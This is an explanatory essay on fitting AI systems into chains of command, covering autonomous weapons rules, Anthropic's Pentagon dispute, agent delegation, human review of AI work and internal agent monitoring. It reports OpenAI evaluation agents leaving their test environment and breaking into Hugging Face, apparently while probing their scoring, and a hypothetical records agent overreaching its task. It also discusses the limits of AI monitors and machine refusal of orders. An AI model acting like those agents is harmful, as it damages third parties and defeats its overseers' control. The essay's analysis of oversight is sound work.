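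The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of war, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people. The treaty would also restrict the development and use of all other autonomous weapons. The organisation's main reason is that the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it hard to protect civilians as the law requires.

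Under such a treaty, the port's gun would probably be legal, with limits on where and when the officer could use it. A weapon that targeted soldiers would be illegal even if it met both the tracking and tracing conditions. The ban on targeting people therefore goes further than a demand for meaningful human control. It also gives commanders a clearer rule, because it is easier to tell whether a weapon targets people than whether someone's control over it is meaningful.

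The Red Cross called the conference a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts have a mandate and a deadline, but the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

The UN General Assembly doesn't need consensus. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Countries have negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons before, when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty made that way could be stricter, but would bind only the states that joined it, and those with the most autonomous weapons might stay out.

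### Whether a supplier may limit a commander

The company that makes the software can also set rules on autonomous weapons. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered his department to require every AI supplier to permit such use, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

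When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in court. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, rejected the first decision. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a military system, but Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government.

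On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second decision by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers interference by "any person", so the supplier doesn't need to be hostile. The majority held that the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what the company said in public. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further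 review.

The judges were deciding what the Pentagon may exclude from its supply chain. They did not decide whether AI models should control weapons, or whether a company is wrong to offer its software on limited terms.

The Pentagon has a good argument based on command responsibility. A commander is accountable for the mission, and software that refuses a lawful order mid-mission can put troops in danger. In effect, someone outside the chain of command has countermanded the order, and the commander can't question or overrule them. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide which weapons a country uses.

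But commanders already accept limits from the people who make their equipment. The directive requires them to use a weapon in keeping with its design and testing, and a supplier may know better than its customer what a model can't do reliably. This argument supports a supplier's limit on autonomous weapons better than a limit on surveillance, which is more plainly a judgment about what a government should do. A company can still make that judgment about its own work and decline the contract. The Pentagon can then buy from another supplier, but excluding the company from other contractors' military work is a much stronger response.

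A commander can plan around a written limit that she has read before the mission. A refusal trained into the model is more dangerous because it may first appear in a situation that nobody tested. The June memorandum requires contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, which addresses Nichols's worry about suppliers switching off their models. Such contracts can't prevent a trained refusal, which only testing is likely to find.

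If suppliers accept every lawful use, the law and the Pentagon's own policy will set the limits on what their models do in weapons. For autonomous weapons, that policy is the directive the president has told the Pentagon to rewrite.

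## How organisations change when machines fill posts

Laws, policies and contracts limit which machines a commander may use, but an organisation still has to fit those machines into its chain of command. A person who becomes a duty officer or records clerk brings a name, a signature that colleagues recognise, and enough sense to ask before doing something odd. When an AI agent fills the post, somebody has to give it an owner, an identity, limits on what it may do and pass on, and a way to raise doubts, and has to keep records of what it does.

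### Owners, identities and limits

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a technical proposal for making agents accountable, separates ownership from delegation. Ownership binds an agent to the person responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a right to act for a limited time. In the rescue service, the head of planning might own the planning agent all year but give it the right to move boats only during one search. If the agent sends a boat to the wrong place, the owner has to explain why it had that right, and the coordinator has to explain what she asked it to do.

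Under the proposal, each agent has its own digital identifier. The owner delegates by issuing a credential, a digitally signed statement of what this agent may do and until when. The credential expires automatically, and the owner can revoke it sooner if the agent misbehaves. An agent without its own identity may have to work under a person's login. The log would then show the coordinator sending a boat at 18:04, when the agent sent it while she was on the radio.

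*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) extends the idea to outsiders. A harbour master who receives an agent's request to close a channel could check who authorised the agent and under what conditions. A valid credential would prove that a person authorised the agent, but not that the person understood what it might do. The paper also argues that companies may be liable for what their agents do, although how the law on people who act for others will adapt to software that learns is uncertain.

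Owners can also limit the authority an agent delegates to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegation that holds only under stated conditions, expires at a set time, passes through no more than a set number of agents, or needs approval from several people, such as two out of three. It concentrates on access to resources, because limiting everything an agent might do is much harder. An agent that is allowed to message boat crews can therefore still send them a wrong message.

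### One task, two agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines delegation as splitting up a task and also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles, limits and intent. Accountability has to stay with people, but authority passes from agent to agent and can grow as it does.

At 18:30 in the coastal search, the coordinator asks the planning agent how many people were aboard the fishing vessel. The planning agent has no access to crew records, so it passes the question to a records agent at headquarters.

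| Who acts | Instruction received | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | "Find out how many people were aboard." | It asks the records agent to "urgently confirm who was aboard and their state of health", because its survival estimates use age and health |
| Records agent | "Urgently confirm who was aboard and their state of health." | It opens the crew list and four medical files, and texts the families to ask who sailed |

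The coordinator gets the right answer, four, but the families learn from a text message that something has happened to the boat. She was not allowed to read medical files, and in this service only the police may contact families. The log shows nothing unusual because the records agent is allowed to read medical files and text families to handle insurance claims.

The authority grew partly because the records agent used its own permissions instead of hers. A service can prevent this by giving each agent in the chain only the rights that everyone before it held and passed on:

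usable rights = coordinator's rights ∩ rights she passed on ∩ rights the planning agent passed on ∩ records agent's own rights

The symbol ∩ means "only what both sets contain". If the coordinator passes on access only to the crew list, the records agent can use nothing else for this task, whatever it is allowed to do for insurance claims. Cancellations must also be passed down the chain. If a skipper tells her the number at 18:32 and she withdraws the question, the records agent must stop as well.

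The authority also grew because "how many" became "who" and "their state of health", a change that a permission check can't detect. Tomašev and colleagues explain this kind of failure with the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking. In current AI systems, safety training and standing instructions set the zone, and the agent complies with anything that doesn't violate them, so small distortions can pass from one agent to the next. If each handover preserved the meaning 98 per cent of the time, ten handovers would preserve it only about 82 per cent of the time.

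A simple precaution is to send the coordinator's original words with each rewritten instruction, so that the next agent or an investigator can compare them. Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a task until somebody can check the result of each part, and delegating it only then. Somebody can check the result of "Photograph every part of this square and send the log", but no amount of splitting makes "Decide whether to call off the search at midnight" checkable, so that decision should stay with a person.

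### Where doubts should go

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question a permitted but ambiguous request, or ask a person to verify it. They expect agents to be bad at this because training inclines them to follow instructions and please whoever gives them. They compare the problem to the "authority gradient" in aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can keep a junior crew member from speaking up.

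An agent that doubts a request should check it with someone outside the chain of agents that passed it on. If the records agent asks the planning agent whether it really wants the medical files, the answer will come from the agent that distorted the original question. The records agent should ask the coordinator or, if she is busy, its owner, and leave the files closed until someone replies. Too many queries would leave the coordinator approving everything again, so the service should count them and check how often they change anything.

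People can also take orders from software. Ride-hailing companies already use software to assign work to drivers, set performance measures and enforce rules of behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues cite research linking such systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs. A skipper who receives his tasks from the planning agent needs to be able to complain to a person with the power to change the agent's settings.

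The framework is a proposal, and parts of it fit poorly with command. Its preferred model is an open market in which agents and people bid for tasks under automated contracts with penalties. This could suit a company buying translations, but a rescue coordinator with people in the water can't wait for bids from agents whose owners she doesn't know. Penalising a bidder that fails to find a survivor also does little to help the survivor.

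### What happened to review at a software company

When machines take over the work, people often keep the job of checking it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies how this checking changed at a company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which somebody normally reviews before it is merged into the program.

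The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

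These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. Combining them with the growth in volume gives a rough picture:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but about nine times as many went through without human review. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment, and the reviewers may or may not have read those changes carefully.

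He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss defects, failures in service and code that is hard to maintain. Review also spreads knowledge of the code, and the company could lose that benefit without an immediate increase in errors. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

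The study recommends deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. The company measured success by merged pull requests, which captured the faster work but not the shift of review from people to software.

Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For those that did, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for much of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50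 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who didn't own the code they were changing, and contributors with little ownership had theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A service that lets staff use agents outside their own area should probably have whoever owns that area review the changes.

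### What "leads" means at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The term comes from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human is in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

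A person still gives the instruction and supervises the work, so leading in this sense isn't command. The figure also doesn't show how closely people supervise. A researcher who checks every result and one who reads only a summary could both be supervising work that Claude "leads".

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Small rating errors could inflate the figure. If Claude really led 20 per cent of the work, and the models wrongly moved 8 per cent of the rest up to AL4, the reported figure would be about 26 per cent. But a constant error rate of that size would have produced a figure of at least 8 per cent in February as well, so it can't explain most of the rise. For errors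 to explain most of it, the rating models or the records would have to have changed, or the errors would have to affect a kind of work that was rare in February.

Outside checks have begun, but they are limited. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. METR, a research organisation, had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment where the evidence was hardest to interpret.

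The company's monitoring figures give more detail about its chain of command. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Software checked every action before an agent carried it out, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system read transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person.

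Business Today reports that the second system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People saw about one in every one to two million through this route. Software has largely taken over the inspector's post as well as the worker's, although researchers presumably also look at their own agents' work.

Whether that is safe depends on what the software misses, and counts of blocked and flagged cases don't measure that. People could read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. But if they read 1,000 and found no serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. At 50 million transcripts a week, that would be 150,000 problems. Random checks can detect common failures, but finding rare ones takes a very large sample or a better idea of where to look.

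### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI lost track of some of its own agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

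METR, which also investigated this case, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test of their abilities had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on another company, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

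An identity credential would not have helped Hugging Face much, because an intruder has no reason to show one. The agents' owner is better placed to notice an intrusion, if it monitors what leaves the test environment and compares logs across agents, because a single agent's log may look harmless when hundreds are working together. Outsiders also need a contact who can quickly find out whether a company's agents are behind an attack, and stop them.

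OpenAI answered for the incident publicly as a company. It published its technical report, and it paused some training, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. On 16 September it announced that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and released six, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A company report can explain what went wrong, but the Australian doctrine of command would also require one person to answer for the evaluation. An organisation can only ensure that by naming the person before the evaluation starts.

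### When every subordinate obeys

OpenAI's agents did something nobody had ordered. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes a different danger, which comes from agents that always do exactly what they are told. Armies work because subordinates break a large order into smaller ones and carry them out faithfully. But subordinates also keep a little independence. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. If someone at the top goes mad, takes a bribe or plans a coup, they may stop the bad order before anyone carries it out.

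Automation removes this independence from the bottom up. A pilot who directs several drones no longer has human wingmen who might hesitate. At the next stage, a lead drone receives an order such as "suppress the air defences in that sector" and directs the others itself. If armies keep replacing each layer, one person could eventually command a force that carries out every order. A hacker, a plotter or a faulty AI system that gained control at the top would then control the whole force. Torges points out that the risk starts well before this extreme, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force.

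An illegal order is more likely to be carried out when fewer people have to agree to it. Suppose a general needs 50 unit commanders to obey such an order, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half a per cent. If only three commanders control the same force, the chance is 73 per cent. If obedient machines hold all the posts, it is 100 per cent. Real officers influence one another, and a coup may succeed without all 50, so the actual difference would be smaller.

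Torges gives human armies somewhat too much credit, since soldiers have often obeyed illegal orders and coups have succeeded because troops followed their officers. Even so, obedient machines remove an uncertainty that human soldiers create for a plotter, who can't be sure beforehand which of them will refuse and may expose the plot by trying to find out.

Subordinates also judge what to pass up the chain of command. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was new and untested, so he discounted the alert and didn't report it to his superiors. A machine built to forward every alert would have passed it on. The Center doubts that an officer could discount dozens of simultaneous, high-confidence alerts from a modern AI system.

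### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Countries with nuclear weapons have long had to control overwhelming force held by a few people. Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from their experience.

Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Methods include cryptographic authentication, which lets a machine verify who sent an order, and better protection for the systems that carry orders. In the coastal search, an aircraft would ignore a recall that lacked the coordinator's digital signature. This check would not prevent the aircraft from following a bad order from the real coordinator.

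Containment limits the damage when one part fails. No single post should control too much of the force, and the machines shouldn't all share one weakness. The rescue service could give two coordinators three aircraft each and buy the aircraft from two suppliers. A stolen password or a faulty update would then affect three aircraft instead of six. The service would need more testing and more coordination between the two groups, and it would lose some of the advantage of having one person direct a whole swarm.

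Soundness of command is a check on genuine orders from the top. The force might need consent from more than one person before it acts, or subordinates might refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two safeguards, because they protect the commander's control, but to resist this one, because it limits that control. The commander usually has to agree to this safeguard, so the person who most needs checking can often block it. A legislature or a court might have to impose it before the machines arrive, while many officers still hold posts that give them some say.

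### The danger of machines that refuse

A machine that can refuse orders might also endanger troops by refusing in the middle of a lawful operation, just as a limit trained in by a supplier might. An enemy who learned the machine's criteria for refusing could try to trigger a refusal, for example by painting a hospital's markings on an ammunition store. INSS treats it as an open question whether autonomous command systems could apply ethical principles reliably under stress, at high speed or when an adversary deliberately interferes.

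Machines also differ from people in how they refuse orders. Fifty officers each judge an order separately, but 50 copies of one program might all accept an illegal order, or all refuse a lawful one while the country is under attack. Machine refusal could therefore become another single point of failure unless the force uses systems with different software, which is also recommended for containment.

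These objections are strong against machines with broad discretion but weaker against machines that can only refuse in narrow cases. A machine that stops and reports has much less power than one that acts against its commander, and an army can test in advance whether it stops in the right cases. But stopping can also do harm, as when an air defence system refuses to fire and lets a missile through. Petrov's decision turned out well because the alert was false, but the same decision during a real attack would have left his superiors without that warning.

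Requiring two people to approve the largest commitments of force avoids most of these problems, because the judgment stays with people who can answer for it. It is the better main safeguard where there is time to use it. It fails if the commander picks a loyal deputy, so somebody outside the commander's control should appoint the second person. A useful backup is to have machines refuse only those orders that are wrong in almost any circumstances.

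The remaining problem is who may override a machine's refusal. If the commander can override it alone, the refusal doesn't check the commander, and if nobody can, a software fault could disable the force. In the rescue service, an aircraft might hold its position and report a conflict instead of entering the helicopter's airspace. The coordinator and the helicopter's pilot could together clear the aircraft to enter, since the pilot knows where the helicopter is and would be the first to suffer from a mistake.
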